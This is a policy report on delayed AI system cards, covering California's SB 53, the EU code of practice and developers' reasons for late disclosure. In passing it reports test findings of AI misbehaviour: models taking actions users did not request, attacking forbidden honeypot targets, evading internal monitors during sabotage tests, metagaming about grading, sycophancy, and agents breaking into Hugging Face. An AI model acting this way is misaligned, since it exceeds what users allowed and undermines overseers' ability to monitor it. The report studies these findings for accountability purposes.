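| General availability of the same model | It was deployed earlier | Only if the model has changed substantially |

Under California's SB 53, the delay is counted from an earlier date than in this report. The lag in the first section's invented example was 42 days, but under SB 53 the card would be 70 days late if the selected partners were using the model and not just testing it.

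The difference could matter for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced, with restricted access, about two weeks before the date on its card. Even without public access to the model, Google would have missed California's deadline if three big assumptions hold: the first users were ordinary customers, the model was above the computing threshold, and no earlier version of the card existed.

A developer that wants to open a preview without a report would have to rely on the exception for evaluation. The law does not make clear whether the developer's purpose or the users' purpose counts. Developers learn from previews, so a company could claim that it opened one mainly to collect feedback. That argument might work for a few hundred volunteers who agree to test a model and report back. It would be much weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google soon opened to all its free users, most of whom were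 presumably using it for their own work or amusement.

SB 53 is weaker on updates because it does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to require a new report. A company could set a high threshold and improve a model in many small steps without ever reaching it. The company must publish its framework and comply with it, so the threshold would at least be public. But a company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so for up to a month outsiders might judge an update by a rule that no longer applies.

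### A three-week lag under SB 53

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro nine months before the law took effect, so it broke no Californian rule. If it released a model above the threshold in the same way today, it would be in violation from the first day of the preview. Neither telling reporters that a report was "forthcoming" nor having finished the tests would be a defence, because the law requires the summary as well as the assessment.

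The card Google published after 22 days might not have satisfied SB 53 either, because it left out the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the law requires a summary of them. If so, the violation would have lasted 34 days, until Google added the results.

The law would also have covered what Google said in the meantime. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. A company that now tells the press it has tested a model for such dangers, after releasing the model but before publishing its system card, risks a penalty if that is untrue. Readers have a little more reason to believe such assurances than they did in April 2025, although they still can't see the evidence.

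A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so early users who wanted the card can't sue under this provision. Smaller frontier developers have the same deadline for publishing basic facts, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. The law doesn't specify whether each day without a report is a separate violation. If a three-week gap counts as one violation, the maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and a far smaller share of Google's revenue. A company in a hurry to launch might accept that fine, though a public lawsuit would probably worry it more.

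### Cards that came on time and still drew complaints

The best-known accusations under SB 53 come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. All concern OpenAI, and none is about lateness.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, together with its system card. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, so a company that ignored it would break the law even if it published the system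 card on time.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal safety advisers. The company has said that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project considered that evidence too weak, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

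OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the card for the model in dispute, when the clarification benefited it. That was bound to attract suspicion, though OpenAI may always have intended this reading. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release.

The September complaint concerns the contents of the cards more directly. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, the company promised to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and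 assigned no tiers in any of their cards.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, and that the newer policy explains how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI did evaluate these models under the older framework, and it put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since readers can learn much of what a tier would show from the card, but weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. The Astra card does report alignment tests, which are relevant to whether a model would escape its developer's control. Without a tier, though, readers can't tell which of the protections promised in May are supposed to apply.

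If the Midas Project is right about the tiers, timing is also at issue, because a large developer has to publish, by the day of deployment, the results of the assessments its framework requires. If a card came out on launch day without one of those results, the card would be on time but the result would be late or missing. The table in the previous section records only the publication date, so it would count this as a lag of zero.

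These remain allegations. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency, but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the February case "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which chooses its own safety plan and then has to follow it and be honest about it.

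A missed deadline would be much easier to prove than either complaint. Anyone can compare a launch date with a publication date, but judging whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy requires access to the model and agreement on how to measure it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report, written in November 2026, says California still had to make basic choices about how to carry this out, including how detailed the frameworks should be. A more precisely worded framework would have left less to argue about in both of OpenAI's cases.

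### New York and Illinois

Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no card published in 2026 could be late under it. For a developer that already complies with California's law, another state's law changes little unless it sets an earlier deadline or requires more information, because people in every state can read a report on a public website. The new laws could matter more for enforcement, since another state might pursue a company that California chose not to.

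### Europe's deadline for the regulator

The EU's AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them one optional way to show they comply. The strictest part of the code applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial edition of the text, includes the commitment to write a Safety and Security Model Report "before placing a model on the market". Developers must give the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, access to the report by the time the model reaches the market.

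The AI Office gets much more information than Californians do. Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the company must hand over all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and explain how it ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can judge the results themselves. It must also provide any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why it used none.

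The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. Officials therefore get the company's conclusion and reasoning at launch but may wait three weeks for the detailed results behind them. The drafters allowed this delay "to facilitate the placing on the market."

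Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the sixteenth business day after release. If the card had been a report to the AI Office, it would have missed even the extended deadline by a day. This comparison is too favorable to Google, because it published no interim report and the seven-page card would have fallen far short of what the code requires.

Updates face a stricter rule when a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier justification. The company must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before the changed version goes on the market. It then has five business days after approving the updated report to give the AI Office access, with the same 15-day extension available. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

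The public is entitled to much less. Companies that sign the code agree to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no date for it. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. Someone could argue that a summary is always necessary because outside researchers often find problems that a company and its regulator miss, but the wording also lets a company argue that showing the AI Office everything is enough. A company could therefore meet every European deadline while people in Europe used the model for months without a card.

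Businesses that build products on a model have a somewhat better claim to information. A company that has signed the code must normally give them what they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations within 14 days of a request. That helps a business that knows to ask and can wait two weeks before choosing a model.

These deadlines apply to the European market, so a company that launches in the United States first does not have to send the AI Office a report until it launches in Europe. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was first released in March 2025.

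### Telling officials before telling the public

Governments can also examine a model themselves before release, and in the United States Executive Order 14409 deals with this kind of access. Officials then don't have to rely on the developer's reported results, as they would with a card. If they find a serious problem, the developer can still fix the model or postpone the launch, whereas a card published on launch day comes too late for either.

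But if the government doesn't publish the results of its examination, early users learn nothing from it and may not even know it took place. Google took five months to disclose the date the British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SB 53 treats informing officials and informing the public as separate duties. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which are exempt from the state's public records law. They must publish the transparency report on their websites. A developer that let federal officials test a model for a month would still have to publish the report by the day it deployed the model in California, unless federal law overrode the state's.

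## The reasons developers give for publishing later

Google and OpenAI have given four reasons for releasing a model without its own card: the model was only a preview, the tests were finished and the report was on its way, the model was not at the frontier, or an older card already covered it. A defender of late cards could also argue that a later card might be more accurate and that a detailed one might help attackers, though neither company seems to have used these arguments.

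### Previews

Google's Tulsee Doshi said Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card because the model was experimental. The technology news site Techsoma summarised her as saying that the full safety report would come once the model was widely available.

Waiting can be sensible because a developer opens a preview partly to find out what is wrong with a model, and may replace it within weeks. A card for the first version could soon describe a model nobody uses. Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and had to revise the card to cover it. People who try a model labelled experimental have also been warned, though vaguely.

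But the argument depends on the preview being small, and this one wasn't. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* acknowledged the label but called it "a rather widespread release", and Google opened the model to all its free users within days. The card was therefore due almost at once by Doshi's own test of wide availability. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

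Google's conduct also fits the explanation badly. Gülen reported that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had declared generally available in February, had no card either. Google then published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro two months before the final version, when the model was still the one it had called experimental in March, so the model's unfinished state can't have been what prevented publication.

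OpenAI handled a much smaller preview differently in June 2026. At the US government's request, it first offered its GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest) to a small group of trusted partners. It published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day. The card includes unwelcome findings, such as a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for. OpenAI promised an updated card for general availability, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed thirteen days later. Its introduction adds one main point, that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models. Much of the text is the same, so writing a card for the preview wasted little work.

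California's law probably required a card for partners like these, so OpenAI deserves only limited credit for writing one. Google did something similar without a legal requirement for Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a May 2025 blog post, *Gemini 2.5*, it said it was taking "extra time" for more safety evaluations, and it limited the mode to trusted testers in the meantime. The card was ready when Google released Deep Think in August. A developer that needs more time can delay the public release of the model along with the card.

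### Tests finished, report to follow

Google also said in April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that only the report was missing, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025). If that was true, early users had the protection of the tests from the start and lacked only a way to confirm it.

While they wait for the system card, outsiders can try jailbreaks on the released model or run published benchmarks, and learn how it behaves with its safeguards on. They can't learn how it behaves without them, how it scored on questions that developers keep private so that models can't memorise the answers, or whether the developer ran its tests before or after the release.

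"Tested" can also cover very different amounts of work. Google's statement of 2 April mentioned only internal evaluations, and it later emerged that the UK AI Security Institute received the model only after its release. Anyone who took "tested" to mean that independent experts had checked the model was mistaken and had no way to find out at the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of the model from 2 to 9 April with the filters for biological content switched off. OpenAI adds that these versions differed slightly from the one it deployed, and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the deployed version. In its email to Fortune, Google could likewise have said who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, when they did so and what testing remained.

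Google could also have given a date for the report, but it promised the dangerous-capability results "soon" and tied the longer technical report to general availability, whose date it would choose itself. Because the company set no deadlines, nobody could accuse it of missing one.

### GPT-4.1 and models behind the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and did not plan to write one. As part of the explanation, spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025).

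This argument is reasonable for the most serious dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking. Testing for these takes time and expert staff, and if a company's more capable models have stayed below its danger thresholds, a weaker one very probably will too. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it already had stronger reasoning models, and two days later it released one of them, o3, with a full card.

But a card also covers how a model behaves, and a weaker model can behave worse. *GPT 4.1* on Kris Yotam's wiki records that two research teams, led by Owain Evans of Oxford and at the security firm SplxAI, independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o. It also records that Mowshowitz, who thought the smaller GPT-4.1 mini an excellent practical model, criticised OpenAI for doing too little safety testing and disliked the precedent. A card might have missed the problem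 too, unless OpenAI had run the right tests. Still, OpenAI was encouraging software developers to switch from GPT-4o, which had a card, to GPT-4.1, which did not. Its launch page reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

OpenAI's later results give more reason to doubt that weaker models are safer. The GPT-5.6 card reports how often each model's answers stayed within OpenAI's rules on deliberately difficult requests, without the surrounding safeguards. On requests for gory content, Sol scored 0.708 and Luna, the cheapest model, scored 0.585. On a test of whether a model avoids overwriting a user's data, Sol scored 0.83 and Luna 0.73. OpenAI also put all three models in its "High" risk category for cybersecurity, which none of its models had reached before February 2026, so a model behind the frontier can now be more dangerous than the frontier models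 of a year earlier.

The programmer Simon Willison noted that before its official launch, GPT-4.1 had been in preview for two weeks as "Quasar", an anonymous model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. People using the preview couldn't have looked up a system card even if one had existed, because they didn't know who had made the model.

OpenAI could have backed up its claim in a page or two, without a 190-page document. It could have named the stronger model it was relying on, given both models' scores on a few dangerous-capability tests, and reported new results on the weaker model's behaviour, which the stronger model's results predict poorly.

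### The Pro versions

OpenAI sells slower, more expensive "Pro" versions of some of its models. A Pro version generally uses the same underlying model but follows several lines of reasoning at once before settling on an answer, a method OpenAI calls parallel test-time compute. When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same.

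The old scores are a fair guide for many tests. A model that refuses to write hate speech once will probably refuse eight times. Repeated attempts make more difference on difficult problems. Suppose a model solves a laboratory problem in 30% of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. In practice the gain is smaller, because the attempts resemble one another and the system won't always pick the right one, but it can still be large enough to make the old scores misleading.

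In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI considered the safety results for GPT-5's reasoning model "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not rerun those tests on Pro. It did test Pro on biology, because the extra computing could raise scores and the model was already near the "High" threshold.

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together but published a card only for Thinking, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Two outside researchers complained that month that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several risky kinds of work and had no public safety results. They had found the problem by accident while testing models on biology research tasks, when they ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version, spent $6,000, and noticed how much better it did. GPT-5.2 Pro had come out in December 2025, also without its own card, and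 they guessed that for at least two months it had been the strongest model available for biology work that could be misused.

They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters also protect it. But they worried about the precedent and the chance that outsiders would underestimate what the best systems could do.

The researchers soon corrected their claim that nobody seemed to have raised the issue before, after readers pointed them to earlier complaints about o3-pro and GPT-5 and to OpenAI's own explanations. They also accepted that Pro was probably Thinking with extra machinery around it, so it was more accurate to call it the best system than the best model. They still recommended that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation quickly test such releases, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company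 had repeated its biology tests on the new Pro version.

The correction weakens their claim that OpenAI released an untested model, but it doesn't resolve the objection that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, raised when o3-pro came out. He argued that system cards are called that because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He said OpenAI should just say so if it had skipped a full assessment because the results would barely differ, or because it was busy with other launches.

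In the April 2026 GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says it generally treats the base model's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where the Pro setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. For instance, it did not run Pro on one set of hacking challenges because the base model had already reached the top of the scale.

Pro's separate results show where the base model's scores were a poor proxy. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the base model scored below the experts' 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. In biochemistry, the base model beat GPT-5.4 Thinking by 1.35 percentage points, and Pro beat it by 8.29. Neither result changed OpenAI's decision. It had already decided to investigate a jump of 30 points in biochemistry, and it was already treating the launch as "High" risk for biology. But if OpenAI had published only the base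 model's scores, readers would have thought the experts were still ahead on the laboratory questions.

Relying on an older card works better when the developer says where it does so. Google DeepMind's new card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for specific topics, such as acceptable use. OpenAI has also become more careful about products that share a model or a name. When it updated the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, it published a new card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the same day and labelled the versions "July" and "August" because both remained in use. In September it added an appendix about "dots", its always-on agents, to the GPT-6 Astra card, although it described them as built on existing capabilities.

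### Waiting for a more accurate card

A developer that waits has time to check its figures and can report what happened when the public used the model. Some failures appear only in public use. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Cards published at launch may also need revision. Seven weeks after publishing the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI updated its section on the model's written reasoning.

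Developers can get some evidence from real use before a full release, though. OpenAI measured sycophancy in early trials of GPT-5 with real users and reported on launch day that it was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a fresh final answer to each, and counted how many answers broke its rules. In the preview card, it forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the estimates with that model's actual record. They were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Replaying old conversations can't reveal uses of a new model that nobody attempted with the old one, so some evidence will always arrive after launch.

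A developer can add that evidence to an already public card. OpenAI has revised the GPT-6 Astra card in this way several times since publishing it on 3 September 2026. It logged two of those revisions on 9 September, and neither corrected a test score.

One revision concerned the alignment tests, which included a trap that OpenAI calls a honeypot. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and hid a second, easier target in the testing equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden targets 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. A sceptical reader might ask whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar traps. The revised section explains that OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and did not build training exercises to match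 it. OpenAI also expanded its warning that a model that never fails a test may still be unreliable elsewhere.

The other revision concerned "metagaming", in which a model thinks about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of simply doing the task. OpenAI clarified that it measures metagaming only where the model writes such thoughts down, and distinguished this from the more serious case in which a model acts on them in a way that undermines the test. It also added examples and removed a chart that had caused confusion.

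These edits do suggest some haste. OpenAI must have known on launch day which tests it had built after training, so it could have explained this then. The health scores it corrected on 22 September were a clearer mistake, which more checking might have caught. But getting those scores right would have been a weak reason to hold back the whole card until then, because users would have spent nineteen days without the cybersecurity findings, the prompt injection results or the news that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

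A late card is not necessarily more accurate. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was three weeks late, and the company still had to revise some of the card's safety figures in May. The argument for waiting is stronger for individual results than for a whole card. A developer that doubts a figure can leave it out, explain why, and publish the rest.

The entry on the health scores in OpenAI's log doesn't give the old values, so someone who relied on them can't see how wrong they were. Keeping earlier versions of the card online would solve this.

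### Keeping details from attackers

A malicious reader could learn a good deal from a carelessly written card, such as which jailbreaks nearly worked, what the filters detect, or which step in growing a virus the model explains best, so developers have good reason to be cautious. But delay helps only if the information becomes less dangerous with time, and most of it doesn't. A laboratory method is just as useful to an attacker a month later, so the developer should leave it out of the card permanently.

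In the GPT-5 system card, published at launch, OpenAI describes some of its defences against prompt injection. The company notes that it has others, which it does not fully describe because of the adversarial nature of these attacks.

Delay makes sense for a flaw that someone is about to fix. Security researchers commonly keep quiet about a software bug until its maker has repaired it, and a developer could do the same with a jailbreak that still works on launch day. That justifies holding back a paragraph for a few weeks, with a note that it is missing, but not the results on bias, hallucinations or health.

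The card for Claude Mythos Preview counts against the argument that a dangerous model needs a late card. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published the 244-page card on 7 April 2026, although it did not intend to release the model to the public because it considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced. It gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had equivalent models. Anthropic published the card even though the case for keeping test results secret was at least as strong for this model as for any other.

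The same card is evidence against the claim that a full report can't be ready by launch. Google took three weeks to publish seven pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic finished this card before any public release. But Anthropic was not trying to release Mythos Preview to the public by a certain date. A company about to launch to millions of users in the same week as a rival is less able to delay the launch until its report is finished.

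OpenAI's launch of Astra is a better test of that situation, since it was a commercial release of the company's most capable model. OpenAI had the card ready at launch, even though Astra was its first model in the highest category of cyber risk. The card included the finding that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The largest developers can therefore have a card ready at launch. A small company with a handful of safety staff may need more time, but that reason did not apply to Google in 2025.

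### A short card first

A developer that can't finish the full card by launch can still publish a short card that day, name the date when the full one will appear, and keep a public log of every change. OpenAI already uses most of these practices. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published alongside the full Astra card, summarizes the launch in a few numbered points, beginning with the cyber rating.

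| Document | When it appears | What it should contain | Nearest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short card | Launch day | Version tested, dates of the tests, result for each severe risk, main safeguards and weaknesses, tests not yet finished | OpenAI's overview for Astra |
| Full card | A date named in the short card | Methods, all results, findings of outside testers, reasons for release | OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6, promised for general availability, without a date |
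| Change log | With each revision | What changed and why, with the old figures | OpenAI's log for Astra, which lacks the old health scores |

The short card would need fixed headings, or a developcould fill it with good news. Fixed headings would also let readers see which results were missing. If Google had published such a card with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, the public would have learned either about the cyberattack alert, at least a month earlier than it did, or that Google had no cyberattack results at release.

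The risk is that a developer never publishes more than the short card. Google came close to this design with its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published that card late and gave no dates for the fuller reports it promised. A limit for public cards could follow the 15-business-day extension in the European code of practice, which would give large developers three weeks to finish writing. Smaller developers could ask for longer if they announced the date on launch day.

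## Who relies on the card in the first weeks

If a developer publishes its full card three weeks after launch, the harm depends on who has to decide whether and how to use the model in those weeks. A large company that takes six months to approve new software loses little, but someone who connects the model to their email on the first day may need the card that same day.

### Users, businesses and software developers

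An individual user mostly has to decide how far to trust the model, including whether to ask it about a symptom, upload a private document or let it send messages unsupervised. The card's results on invented facts, health answers, privacy and prompt injection are relevant to these decisions. Someone who chooses badly can usually switch to another chatbot at no cost, though switching won't undo a leak of a private document.

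A business has to choose between models, often for a year or more. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that once cards were standard, potential users could make well-informed comparisons between models, but that requires a card for every candidate. A business can learn a new model's strengths without a card, because the developer advertises them. Google claimed large leads on benchmarks when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but didn't publish the prompt injection results until June. Until the card appears, the business can run its own trial, question the developer or wait, all of which take time or money.

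Software developers who build on a model through its API (the connection that lets other programs send it requests) have to decide which protections to add to their own products. Puhlfürß and colleagues note that the people who use model documentation are often developers checking that their own systems meet laws and standards. Developers also need to know how a new model's behavior differs from that of the one it replaces. OpenAI reported in its preview card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions nobody had asked for. A developer who read that could make the program ask for confirmation before it deletes a file. Without the card, the developer would have to discover the problem in testing or hear about it from a customer who had lost a file.

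### What a card lets researchers do

An outside safety group with two weeks and enough money for one study of a new model can use the card to choose what to test. It can look for results close to a danger threshold, or for tests the developer skipped. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it held no expert sessions probing Claude Opus 5 for biological risks, so a group with the right experts could hold one.

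Next, the group can look up the same test in the cards for earlier models. It has to check that the conditions match, including the number of attempts the model got. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting test results, recommends stating other conditions that matter, including which languages the developer tested, whether a test used images or only text, and which prompts it used.

The group can then pick a specific claim to replicate. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer reporting that its model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a public test set. To check this, a researcher needs the prompts, the exact model version, the scoring rules and the procedure for judging whether an answer counts as a refusal. If the researcher gets 80% under the same conditions,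 either the developer made a mistake or the model has changed since the test.

Many researchers get stuck at this last step. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that developers typically withhold the prompts and the instructions given to human raters. When developers claim that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons, they almost never publish the test procedure or the reasons for the threshold. The most consequential claims therefore tend to be the hardest to check. Vishwarupe and colleagues found this true even of Claude Mythos Preview, which they considered the best current case of disclosure. A card published at launch thus helps researchers choose what to study more than it helps them repeat the developer's tests.

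Without a card, the group can still run public benchmarks and try jailbreaks, but it has to guess where the model is weak. It may spend its two weeks repeating a test the developer has already done well. Broad testing is also expensive for a small group. The two researchers who warned about GPT-5.4 Pro had earlier spent $6,000 running its predecessor on biology tasks.

### Policymakers

A policymaker tracking risk wants to know whether models are getting close to a dangerous level and whether to act. The most useful parts of a card for them are the dangerous-capability results and the developer's judgement of how those results compare with its thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes pre-deployment tests as early indicators of how a model may affect society, and warns that people may mistake them for assurances of safety.

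A three-week delay in publishing the card makes little difference to a bill that takes a year to pass, but it matters more to an agency deciding whether to warn hospitals and power companies about a model that is unusually good at hacking. Government institutes that test models themselves depend least on the card, while a state legislator with a small staff may have no other source of information about the model.

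Even cards published at launch are hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. A policymaker who wants to follow one risk across companies must first find where each company reports it.

### Do cards change what people do?

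The best evidence comes from an experiment in 2022. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied Hugging Face when it held 74,970 models. Only 32,111 had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This doesn't show that cards attract users, since people with a popular model have more reason to write a card for it.

To test the effect directly, the researchers chose 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote new cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the following week. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card, because downloads of all models may rise or fall together.

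In the batch of 16, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. In the batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and would have reduced downloads in the comparison group too. The batch of 16 is also small enough that a few models that happened to become popular could account for much of its rise. The experiment suggests that a card can increase downloads, but not reliably. It can't show whether anyone read the part about the model's limitations.

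Cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models on Hugging Face had one. The median card was 238 words long, and the longest was about 2.8 million words.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on the site. The most downloaded tenth had cards with a median of 451 words, against 234 for the least downloaded 80%. The difference is modest. A random model from the popular group would have a longer card than a random model from the other group about 65% of the time. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers. Users may want instructions more than warnings, or the makers of popular models may have more time to write.

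Safety information seems to matter less. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted words related to safety and governance in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models and found practically no relation between that count and a model's popularity. Since all 500 models were popular, a relation would have been harder to detect than in Wu's wider sample. Still, the study offers little evidence that a thorough safety section brings a developer more downloads.

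A more complete card isn't a dependable sign of a better model either. In a sample of 500 models, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed. Of the cards it examined, 96% had no section on bias, risks and limitations.

These studies concern downloads of mostly small models, so they are only indirect evidence about the system cards of OpenAI or Anthropic. In interviews about card designs for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant remarked that some people read all the documentation first and others only when they "run into a challenge". If the second habit is common, many readers wouldn't look for a card until the second or third week, when something went wrong. A card published a week after launch would serve these readers almost as well as one published at launch, but they would notice a 42-day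 delay.

The closest study of organisations that buy AI is *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which concerns American local governments. Vendors who want to sell to these governments often fill in an AI FactSheet, a public form with 23 questions. The study draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors gave no performance results in 21 of the 39 forms, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number.

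One buyer cared only whether a system solved the problem, not how it worked, while another was always thinking about the training data. Because the forms contained so little information, agencies often relied on general certificates of good security practice instead. They also used vague answers as a starting point for further questions. If businesses use system cards the same way, they can still ask questions without a card, but it is harder for them to know what to ask. For example, a company that had never heard of prompt injection would have been very unlikely to ask Google for its leak rates.

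### Reading on other people's behalf

Hardly any of ChatGPT's users will open a card of nearly 200 pages, but journalists, buyers and researchers read it for them, so when it comes out can still matter to those users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly argues for public disclosure on the ground that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms from technology. This is a policy argument, and the report does not measure how many people read the disclosures.

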